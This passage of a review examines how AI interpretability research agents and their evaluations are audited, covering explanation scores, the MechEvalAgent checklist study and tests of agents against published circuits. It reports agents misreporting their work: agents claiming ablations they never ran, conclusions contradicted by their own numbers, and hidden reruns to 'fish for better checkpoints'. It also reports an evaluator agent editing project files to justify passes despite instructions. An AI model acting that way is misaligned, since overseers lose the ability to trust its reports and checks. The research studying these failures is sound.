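The human descriptions still have the lowest average score, by 14 to 16 points. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human descriptions are better and that the scorer couldn't apply them. Some examples support this. For one feature, the one-shot description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. It scored 59%. Both descriptions cover any text containing "so far", so the scorer probably had trouble with the wording. However, the researchers judged the human descriptions by criteria they wrote themselves, so their preference is weak evidence that the descriptions are more accurate.

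### What an explanation score measures

Detection and fuzzing measure how well a description helps a particular language model predict activations. In the earlier two-number example, the description "Portuguese text" would get a perfect score for both features, although only one of them can make the model write Portuguese.

These scores can even be lower for a correct causal description. One of the 27 features predicts that the next word will relate to applications. A human-written description of this got a detection score of 55%, while a one-shot description of the input pattern got 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of all features are of this kind. They gave their agent a steering tool for such features, but it seldom used the tool because steering didn't improve its score. On another feature, the agent made 45 attempts at rewording its description to gain 2%, without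 running any further experiments.

A gain of that size may be noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features, and counted 0.75 or more as good. Detection was the most stable score overall, but when they drew a new random sample of example texts, its reliability was only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change. Averages over many features were steadier. The two-point difference between the agent and the one-shot method is therefore weak evidence of which is better, but the humans' deficit is probably too large to be noise.

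More interpretable SAEs tend to be somewhat better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.30 between interpretability and steering scores. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An evaluation has to include an intervention to score a causal claim. Paulo and colleagues proposed a score that measures how much intervening on a feature makes it easier to guess the feature's description from the model's text. DAFI, the agent from Liu and colleagues, has a separate output score. The agent amplifies or suppresses a feature, records which tokens become more or less likely, and revises its description if it doesn't match those changes. DAFI's output score was 66.7%, against 27.8% for an existing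 method that describes the token changes in one attempt. Claude Code, with the same pipeline and no budget limit, scored 54.8% on a smaller set of 25 features. It did better than DAFI at describing what activates a feature, 94.0% to 91.4%, but used about 17 times as many tokens.

Liu and colleagues also used DAFI's descriptions to choose features for steering in Gemma-2-2B. Over a range of cut-offs, the chosen features scored 23.2% better than an unfiltered set and 30.5% better than features chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score. These figures imply that the older output score did slightly worse than no filter, although it had helped in the larger Gemma model. An output score from one neutral prompt evidently doesn't always apply to the prompts where people want to steer, so an agent should also test its candidates on those prompts.

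## Reports that claim more than the experiments show

An *overclaim* is a conclusion stronger than the experiment behind it can support. For example, an agent can report that a feature controls the model's output when it has measured only which texts activate the feature. The measurements may be correct, but readers will believe something that nobody tested. To find an overclaim, a reader has to compare the claim with its evidence.

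### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability. *Association* concerns what occurs together in ordinary runs. *Intervention* concerns the average effect of changing part of the model. *Counterfactual* questions concern whether the output of a particular run would have been different if that part had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. The table gives an overclaim for each level, using invented numbers for the Mary and John task.

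| Level | Evidence | Supported conclusion | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | In 95 of 100 runs, a head attends to the name that the model outputs | The head's attention predicts the answer | "The head makes the model choose the name" |
| Intervention | Patching the head lowers the average logit difference over 100 prompts from 4 to 2 | On prompts like these, the patch weakens the preference for the right name on average | "On this prompt, the model answered 'Mary' because of this head" |
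| Counterfactual | On one prompt, the patch changes the answer from "Mary" to "John" | With the patch, the model would have answered this prompt differently | "This is the circuit for the task" |

A model may contain information that predicts an answer without using it. For example, a simple classifier could identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, with more than 97% accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues recount that removing the information such classifiers use hardly affected BERT's ability to predict words.

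An average doesn't show what happened on a particular prompt. If the average falls from 4 to 2, the value could have fallen by 2 on every prompt, or by 4 on half of them and not at all on the rest. An agent can check a particular prompt by rerunning it with the patch, since a transformer computes essentially the same logits each time it runs on the same text. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard that also requires the experimenter to specify what stays fixed. With an ordinary patch, the rerun measures the total effect.

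A result on one prompt may not hold on others. Calling a set of components "the circuit" also implies that no other set could produce the behavior, which a single patch can't establish.

Comparing levels won't catch every overclaim, because an agent can run the right kind of experiment, get a weak or negative result, and report it as a success.

### Thirty projects and a checklist

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, audited 30 interpretability projects by comparing each write-up with its code and rerunning the experiments. Twenty projects came from a research agent built on Scribe, a tool that lets coding agents work in notebooks, which keep code and its results together. In ten of these, the agent tried to replicate a known finding, such as the indirect-object circuit, using a hypothesis given in its instructions. In the other ten, it worked on open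 questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were code repositories published by human researchers.

The checklist has 23 pass-or-fail items in three groups:

- *coherence*: whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the main choices have a justification;
- *reproducibility*: whether the code runs and computes what it should, and whether a second attempt gives results within 5% of the first;
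- *generalizability*: whether the finding holds for at least one new model or input.

MechEvalAgent, an evaluation agent that runs on Claude Code, applied the checklist. For the second attempt, a fresh session of the same model received the plan and the code but not the report. MechEvalAgent evaluated every project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed even once.

Five coherence items bear most directly on overclaiming:

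| Check | Projects that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The write-up includes error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests | 24 |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 7 |
| The main choices and conclusions have a justification | 7 |
| The effects are large enough to matter | 2 |
| The conclusions match the recorded results | 1 |

The figure of 1 follows from the average failure rate for the five checks, which was 27.3%.

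All 20 agent projects lacked error bars or statistical tests, compared with 4 of the 10 human projects. Bai and colleagues also report that 80% of projects failed on coherence. That is 24 projects, the same number that lacked statistics, so no project failed on coherence for other reasons alone, and the 80% figure is a rate of missing statistics. Leaving out error bars isn't an overclaim in itself, but readers can't tell a small effect from noise without them. The share of projects with missing justifications (7 of 30, or 23%) is closer to a rate of overclaiming, but that item also covers unexplained design choices.

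Pass rates across the whole checklist were similar, at 78.9% for the human projects, 75.0% for the replications and 75.7% for the open questions. This isn't a fair comparison of agents and people, because the human projects were larger, covered different topics and weren't checked on following instructions. Both groups did badly on the code checks, which failed 60% of the time on average, and more than 90% of all projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Every failure to generalize occurred in a human project, partly because human researchers often write demonstration code for one model architecture.

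### Conclusions that the agent's own numbers contradict

In its replication of the indirect-object study, the agent wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But in the agent's own verification, the circuit had kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference. If the full model's difference was 3.5, the circuit's was about −0.15, a slight preference for the wrong name. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published kept 87%. The agent had run a suitable causal test, and its circuit had failed. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have relied on published work it remembered from training.

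In another project, the agent proposed a circuit that recognizes unanswerable questions. It ran a good control, comparing ablation of the circuit with a random ablation. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as the random ablation, but the agent still described the circuit as important. MechEvalAgent pointed out the contradiction, while the human expert noted only that the justification was insufficient.

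Only the indirect-object project failed the check that conclusions match results. The unanswerable-question project must have passed it despite also containing a contradiction, so the check undercounts contradictions. Both contradictions were visible without rerunning anything, because the agent had already recorded the numbers.

Other problems showed up only in a rerun. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, and MechEvalAgent's second attempt gave 0.72. The agent had scored the circuit on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave a better score, so the choice of examples didn't inflate the result, but readers would have thought the score was based on more examples than it was.

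Agents in physics have made the same kind of mistake. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), 15 agents had to find a measurement that distinguishes types of particle, and 4 of them defended their choice with physics that their own data contradicted. One agent correctly rejected a false belief that the researchers had planted in its instructions, but then defended its choice with three claims that its tables refuted. It could evidently check a claim against data, but didn't do so for its own explanation.

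### How reliable MechEvalAgent is

Human experts applied the same checklist, taking 2.2 hours per project on average, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items. MechEvalAgent caught 67 (77%) of the 87 failures the experts found. It also reported 51 issues that the experts had missed.

Because most items pass, raters would often agree by chance. Two raters who each passed a random 75% of items would agree 62.5% of the time, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. But on the coherence checks, which matter most for overclaims, agreement was 90% to 100% for most items, as the table above shows.

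Not all of the 51 further issues are confirmed mistakes, because some came from different readings of the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent counted repeated blocks of code as redundant even when they ran on different inputs, and the experts usually didn't. Most of the issues that only MechEvalAgent found concerned reproducibility and generalizability. 55.3% of the reproducibility failures were found only by MechEvalAgent, compared with 22.6% of the coherence failures.

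The experts were sometimes wrong, as when they criticized the agent for switching to a different model without a reason, although the code switched only if the first model failed to load. In a project on multilingual instructions, an expert caught an error that MechEvalAgent had missed. The agent under review had reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as though it applied to the full task, but the value came from translation alone.

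In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade edits. Bai and colleagues then restricted its file access and tracked every change. They also found that it tended to avoid negative verdicts and used ambiguities in the checklist to award passes. Counting an item as failed if it fails in any of three runs partly offsets this leniency.

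The study has several weaknesses:

- Only one expert reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed with each other.
- All three experts were authors of the paper. They also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reasoning, at above 4.7 out of 5.
- They compared their verdicts with only one of its three runs.
- The second attempt at each agent project used the same model as the first, so both attempts could share a mistake.

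Bai and colleagues also tested two weaker evaluators, one that read only the final report and one that could see the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, mostly because they marked too many items as failed. This shows that an evaluator can't judge reproducibility from a report. It is weaker evidence about overclaims, because the second evaluator didn't attempt the coherence checks, even though those checks didn't require running code.

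### Ablations that never happened

Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, has described agents that reported ablation studies their code did not contain. Other agents claimed to have validated a result causally, but their checks involved no intervention. In one indirect-object project, the agent's "validation" tested only whether each component was on the agent's own list of starting components, so any circuit drawn from that list would pass regardless of what its components did.

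Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, concluded from case studies like these that agents know words such as "ablation" and "patching" but not the procedures behind them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent that studied unanswerable questions ran an ablation and a random control, and Claude Code intervened in about half of the planted-circuit tasks where nobody told it to. Agents can often carry out these procedures, but readers can't assume that they did so in any given study.

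One of the ten human repositories that Bai and colleagues audited was also missing the code for two sets of published experiments. But researchers may run an experiment and forget to upload the code. An auditor can often inspect the full record of an agent's run, so the absence of an ablation from that record is much stronger evidence that it was never run.

The rates come from studies of general research agents rather than interpretability agents:

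- *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) measured how often the experiments an agent ran differed from its plan. The rate was 17.9% for Claude Code, 20.5% for OpenAI's Codex and 33.3% for Kimi Code.
- *ScientistOne* (2026) compared the method described in each paper with the submitted code. The two matched in 3 to 12 of 15 papers for four existing systems, and in 14 of 15 for a new system that checks its claims before finishing the paper. One of the low scores arose partly because judges objected to extra code that wasn't part of the method.
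- *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found descriptions of experiments that never took place, even though the writing agent had explicit instructions not to include any. They often appeared in sections on ablations or analysis, where reviewers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of 15 open scientific problems, and an automated judge passed only 21 of them on integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The +0.13 for the neuron in the multilingual project was a mistake of this kind.

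Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check, because it would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the text around a number with the labels in the results files. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were also fine, so its failure to certify a claim isn't evidence against the claim.

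The pass rate of 21 in 135 also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a second automated judge passed twice as many as the first.

### Shortcuts, selected results and critic agents

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* is an interpretability company's account of several months of working with agents. It describes three habits that come from excessive optimism:

- *Shortcutting*: the agent cuts a corner to get a result. One agent that couldn't download a dataset planned to plot the trend it would have expected to see.
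- *P-hacking*: the agent presents a negative result as a positive one, for example by featuring the one input in 100 that worked.
- *"Eureka"-ing*: the agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough, for example by accepting an accuracy of 100% at face value.

These habits need different checks. Comparing the report with the full set of results would expose the selected input but not the bug, because the report would match the faulty results. To find the bug, someone would have to inspect the code or try a case where the method ought to fail.

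Goodfire uses three kinds of critic agent. One reviews an experiment after it ends, another monitors the session and intervenes when it detects a shortcut, and a third discusses the session with a human researcher. The critic can run on a different model from the agent it reviews. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire gives examples rather than rates, so it isn't clear how many overclaims the critics catch or how often they raise false alarms.

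A critic also helps only if the agent acts on its objections. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each of two unpublished research questions. One was how to detect when the kind of data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, has changed. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. The expert who reviewed the agent's paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

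The agent's own reviewer had made the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish a general negative result. In both projects the agents usually responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This is the right response to an overclaim, but here it didn't satisfy the human expert.

Kirgis and colleagues also searched the agents' logs and code for hidden or misrepresented experiments and found none. The agents had dropped their initial, more exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them. An agent can evidently report every experiment honestly and still draw too broad a conclusion from the results.

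Goodfire expected many of the bad habits to disappear as models improved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) found some of them in much newer models. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training language models. Both models struggled, and both reran nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all.

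Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

Owen and Bye credit GPT-5.6 Sol with an improvement 15% as large as the one human researchers had achieved, after excluding gains from outside the task's scope and allowing for slower training. Fable 5 reported an improvement but had made none. Both models also described their methods as newer than they were.

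Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra based its own method on it without saying so. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to the score. These results come from a single task outside interpretability, so they don't show how often interpretability agents write misleading reports. They do show that more capable models can still write them, sometimes after recognizing the problem in their own reasoning.

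### How often human papers overclaim

Agents learned to write about circuits from human papers, which often use strong causal language. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned a level to each claim's method and a level to its wording. In 99 of the 185 claims with a valid score (53.5%), readers could take the wording to claim more than the method supports. The gap was two levels for 23 of these claims, as when researchers train a classifier on activations and write that the model "encodes" a concept.

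The exact rate depends on how a few common words are read. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can extract the information, and "the circuit" may just mean the one they found. The rate falls to 47.0% without the claims that rest only on such conventions. When the same model classified the claims again through an automated procedure, the rate was 41.9%. The study also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

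Papers written by people can also leave out the assumptions behind a causal claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audits ten well-known papers, including the indirect-object study and Makelov and colleagues' warning about subspace patches. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the causal conclusion to follow from the experiment. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a normally dormant route.

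| Result of the audit | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A section that states the identification assumptions | 0 |
| A partial discussion of them | 6 |
| A test that could have shown an assumption to be false | 0 |
| A score such as faithfulness used as causal support, with no separate statement of assumptions | 5 |
| The same, but with some caveats | 3 |

Both papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is across the field.

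Two people then coded a larger set of 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether a paper has such a section, so this adds little to the first result. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how they settled disagreements.

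A missing assumptions section is also a milder fault than a conclusion that contradicts the data. Wang and colleagues never listed their assumptions, but they reported where their circuit fell short and which parts they couldn't explain. An agent that copied the style of their paper would fail the audit even if it were just as careful as they were.

None of these studies establishes whether agents overclaim more often than people. Joshi and colleagues and Lin and Liu examined only human papers. Bai and colleagues applied the same coherence checks to agent and human projects, and the only project whose conclusions didn't match its recorded results was an agent's. One failure among 20 agent projects and 10 human ones is too few to show a difference. The gap in statistical reporting is much larger and may be the easiest to close, since the research agent could report error bars if its instructions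 required them.

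## Agreement with human analyses as a test of agents

An agent's report can match its own experiments and still describe the wrong mechanism. To check the mechanism, researchers often give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. A high score on such a test is evidence of good research only if three premises hold:

1. The human analysis is right.
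2. The judge who compares the two explanations matches them fairly.
3. The agent worked out its answer from its experiments.

If the first two premises hold, a mismatch means that the agent was wrong. A match is harder to interpret because the agent may have remembered or guessed the answer. Haklay and colleagues ran this test on six published circuits and found problems with all three premises.

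### Six circuits, one agent and one judge

For each circuit, human researchers had sorted the components into groups with a shared role, such as the name movers.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than: continue "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
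| Acronyms: complete "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored Objects: name the colour of one of several objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity Tracking: name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

The total for Entity Tracking counts a head once for each group it belongs to. The first circuit has 18 heads instead of the published 26 because the test leaves out the eight backup name movers, which are some of the hardest cases.

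The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, investigated every component three times and made 6,382 tool calls in total. Claude then sorted each set of descriptions into groups five times, which gave 15 groupings per task. The judge was GPT-5. It read one of the agent's descriptions at a time and picked the human description that fitted best. Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose description the judge matched to the right human group.
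- *Cluster functionality accuracy* uses the agent's description of a whole group. For each of the agent's groups, it is the share of members that belong to the human group the judge picked, and the score is the average over the groups.
- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions. A program pairs the agent's groups with human groups, one to one, in the way that makes the most components agree, and counts the share that do.

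Suppose the human groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and the agent's are {a, b} and {c, d, e}. The groupings agree on four of the five components, so assignment accuracy is 80%. If the judge matches the agent's first group description to {a, b, c} and its second to {d, e}, cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 83%. If the agent describes its second group so badly that the judge matches it to {a, b, c} instead, only c counts in that group, and cluster functionality accuracy falls to 67% while assignment accuracy stays at 80%.

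### A tie with a system that chose no experiments

Haklay and colleagues also built a *one-shot system*, in which Claude Opus 4.1 reads a fixed batch of results and describes the component in a single pass. The batch contains the output of every tool on 10 prompts, with randomly drawn counterfactuals for the patches. The agent and the one-shot system both scored fairly well on most tasks but usually fell short of full agreement with the experts. Neither was consistently better.

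The paper plots accuracy for each task, but a system can score well on several tasks without understanding the circuit. In the Greater-Than circuit, one group in the human analysis contains all the MLPs and the other contains all the heads, so sorting the components by type gives an assignment accuracy of 100%. On other tasks, position helps, because the system has the token position at which each component acts and Claude sorts the components separately for each position. Putting all the heads at a position into one group would get 10 of the 18 heads right on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 (56%) and 20 of 27 on Colored Objects (74%).

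The agent may have tied with the one-shot system because its extra experiments taught it nothing, or because the scores can't register what it learned. The published trace for head 9.9, a name mover, at least partly supports the second explanation. Before the agent chose any experiment, it received attention patterns and logit-lens readings for 10 prompts, which showed the head giving more than 0.8 of its attention to the recipient's name and strongly promoting that name. The agent's first hypothesis was already that the head finds the person who isn't giving and promotes that person's name, which is enough to match "name mover". Its later experiments, on other verbs, swapped names and non-human nouns, could only change details beyond what the judge needed for a match.

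Haklay and colleagues consider the ability to test and refine a hypothesis a key advantage of the agent, and they criticize the evaluation for ignoring it. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the advantage is real, and in this trace some of the later experiments made the description worse. As an earlier section described, the agent concluded that head 9.9 carries position and not the name itself.

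### Errors in the answer key

The human analysis of the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M labels head 2.6 a *previous token head*, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

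The label might still be a reasonable summary of what the head does on the original task, since ordinary text is a much broader test. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the source of the Colored Objects circuit, acknowledges that the same components may behave differently in other circumstances. But an agent that tries new prompts, as this one's instructions require, will encounter those circumstances and may lose marks for accurately describing how the components behave in them.

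The Entity Tracking circuit has a larger problem of this kind. Its prompts list which object is in which box and end with a phrase like "Box F contains the". The human analysis labels 40 of the heads *value fetchers*, meaning they attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. The table shows how often each result occurred for five of them, as a share of prompts.

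| Head | Attended most to the right object | Logit lens favoured a wrong object from the prompt | Patching raised the right object's probability by at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 21.25 | 20% | 62% | 15% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Heads 18.3 and 15.5 fit the label well. Heads 24.5 and 21.25 usually promote a wrong object, and head 14.13 almost never attends most to the right object. Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most to the right object on more than half of the prompts.

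The label has some basis, though. The published example has seven objects, so a head that attended to one at random would choose the right one 14% of the time, and 37 of the 40 heads did better than that. The patching results also don't suggest that many of these heads generally work against the right answer, since no head exceeded 18%. The heads seem to favour the right object as a group, but the label is wrong for some of them. An agent would probably lose a mark for describing head 24.5 correctly and gain it for repeating the group's label.

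Even in the best-studied circuit, it is uncertain exactly which heads belong. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) re-analysed the indirect-object circuit by tracing how each activation's deviation from its average influences later components. It reports "significant but not perfect agreement" with the published heads. For example, it didn't find induction head 6.9 but did find head 5.10, which isn't in the published circuit. The two analyses are also not fully independent, because the re-analysis partly followed Wang and colleagues in choosing which positions to search.

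The answer key also includes guesses, such as the unproven hypothesis that the negative name movers help prevent overconfident errors. And because researchers often claim more than their experiments show, an agent can sometimes match a human analysis by making the same overclaim.

Haklay and colleagues conclude that their systems' interpretations were more accurate than the published ones in some cases. They don't say how many, so we can't correct the scores for them. Errors in the published interpretations could lower a careful agent's score, particularly on Entity Tracking, where the doubtful label covers nearly two thirds of the components.

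### What the judge rewards

The judge must pick one of the human descriptions, so an agent's description with serious mistakes can earn full marks if the alternatives fit it less well. For example, the agent's final report on head 9.9 makes a mistake about position but describes the head as attending to the recipient and promoting that name. "Name mover" fits this much better than any of the other five groups in the circuit, so the judge would probably count the report as correct. The scores therefore can't measure most of the errors described in earlier sections, such as a poor baseline or a misread patch.

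A forced choice can also penalize a good description, because two valid explanations of a head may differ in how abstract they are. If an agent writes that a head "retrieves the relevant item from the context", the judge has little basis for choosing between two groups that both retrieve something.

GPT-5 had another weakness as a judge, because it too could recall part of the indirect-object circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit, it correctly named heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, 10.7 as a negative name mover, and 5.8 and 6.9 as induction heads. But it wrongly listed head 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and described two of the duplicate token heads as previous token heads.

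The agent's report on head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number. If the judge sees the number, it can match the report to "name mover" from memory, regardless of the description. Haklay and colleagues don't establish that this happened. Removing the numbers before judging would rule it out, and a "none of these" option would stop the judge from accepting a bad description just because the others are worse.

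Having people match a sample of the descriptions would also help. Khan and colleagues compared their automated graders with human raters, while Haklay and colleagues describe no such check. The judge may well be reliable, since choosing among a few options is simpler than most grading. But its reliability is worth measuring before the judge is used, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores language models give to descriptions of single features can change a lot with small changes in procedure.

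### Memory and informed guesses

According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the indirect-object task is the most-replicated task in research on circuit discovery. *CircuitKIT* is a software toolkit that uses the published heads to check whether its six search algorithms work. This is a sensible check for a fixed search algorithm, which can't draw on the paper that reported the heads, but a language model was very likely trained on that paper and may recall the answer.

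Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the circuit's name and one example sentence, without tools or web access, and asked which heads the circuit contains and what they do. In the published answer, Claude put 16 of the test's 18 heads in the right group. It omitted the two negative name movers, added a head that isn't in the circuit, and listed head 2.2 under two roles, one of them wrong. A system that ran no experiments and repeated this answer would therefore score about 89% on component functionality.

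Ordinary runs showed little sign of this knowledge. Claude didn't mention recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Searching the transcripts for borrowed vocabulary would have caught that description but missed the broader problem. Asking the model directly, outside the test, was much more informative.

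Neither system matched the human analysis perfectly, even on this circuit, which surprised Haklay and colleagues. Claude evidently doesn't always use the published answer, even though it has learned it.

On Entity Tracking, Claude showed no sign of remembering the paper. Every time Haklay and colleagues asked, it answered that it didn't know of a circuit by that name. It then offered a plausible account anyway:

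1. Early heads link each object to its box.
2. Later heads store the link where other heads can reach it.
3. When the prompt asks about a box, heads look for the earlier mention of that box.
4. Late heads attend to the object there and copy it to the output.

The last step of Claude's guess is close to the human description of the value fetchers, which make up 63% of the components. The guess is weaker on the rest of the circuit. In the human analysis, several groups of heads find the *position* of the right object and pass it on, but Claude didn't mention this. Claude also suggested that the late heads would be in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small. The value fetchers in LLaMA-7B are in layers 14 to 29. An informed guess would be expected to contain mistakes like these, and they make it less likely that Claude was recalling the paper without saying so.

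Guessing is easier because the six tasks resemble one another. Two are the same task in different models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* chose Colored Objects partly because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the indirect-object circuit's. Both circuits have heads that detect a repetition, heads that pass on which item matters, and heads that copy the answer. An agent that knows the indirect-object circuit therefore has a good template for the Colored Objects circuit. The Acronyms circuit also has copying heads and previous token heads.

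Newer models may have a further advantage, because Haklay and colleagues listed the heads and roles for all six circuits in an appendix published in March 2026. A model trained on that paper could have memorized every answer. Planted circuits, which Khan and colleagues used, avoid this problem as long as their answer keys stay out of the training data.

### Mixing noise into the results

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments on the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before either system saw them. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

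$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At noise level α = 0 the experimental results are accurate, and at α = 1 they are entirely shuffled. A system that ignored its experiments and answered from memory would do equally well at every noise level. Both systems' accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially at higher levels. Repeated runs with different random seeds showed a similar pattern.

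The flat part of the curve might not be evidence of memory. Suppose, for example, that a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the recipient's name and 0.02 to each of ten other tokens, and the shuffle moves the 0.80 to one of those other tokens.

| α | Recipient's name | The token that received the 0.80 | Each remaining token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
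| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

At α = 0.7, the name still stands out from the other nine tokens. If the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves while the name stays high, so a careful reader could find the pattern from ten prompts. The logit lens would be even easier to read, because its false peak would usually land on an irrelevant word from the whole vocabulary. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the systems may have recovered the original pattern despite the noise.

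The fall above 0.7 is more informative because it shows that the systems' answers depended on what they read, so memory that ignores the evidence can't explain the whole score. But it doesn't show that Claude could have worked out the roles without its memory of the paper. Claude might recognize a name mover from a head's attention to the recipient, then fill in the rest from that memory. Scrambling the results would remove this cue, and accuracy would fall just as it would for an agent that reasons from scratch.

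The agent's instructions could also have contributed to the fall in accuracy, because they require it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, which are false at α = 1. An agent that remembered the right answer but followed its instructions would report a conclusion based on the false results. The test therefore doesn't show how much memory helped when the results were accurate. It also covers only one task, so it doesn't address informed guessing on the others.

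Swapping heads' roles, as suggested earlier for planted circuits, would separate some of these possibilities. In GPT-2 small this takes no training. The model adds the outputs of the 12 heads in each layer, so a researcher can reorder the heads within a layer without changing what the model computes. The head that was 9.9 might then be 9.2, and an agent that remembers roles by head number would give wrong answers. This still wouldn't catch an agent that recognizes a head by its attention pattern and recalls the role it has read about. Catching that agent would require a circuit with roles it hasn't read about.

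### Swapping the weights of similar heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two heads perform the same function, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

An attention head's *KQ* weights determine where it attends, and its *OV* weights determine what it writes. The two sets can be exchanged separately, which is useful when heads share only one of these behaviors. For example, a negative name mover attends to names much as a name mover does but writes the opposite, so exchanging the OV weights should change the predictions more than exchanging the KQ weights.

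For each pair of heads, the researchers made both exchanges and compared the model's next-token predictions before and after. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 if they are identical and, measured in bits, 1 if they have no outcome in common. For example, if the model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and the KQ exchange reverses these figures, the divergence is 0.28 and its square root is 0.53. If the OV exchange changes nothing, the distance between the heads is half that square root, about 0.26. Haklay and colleagues measured the distances on 40 examples per task.

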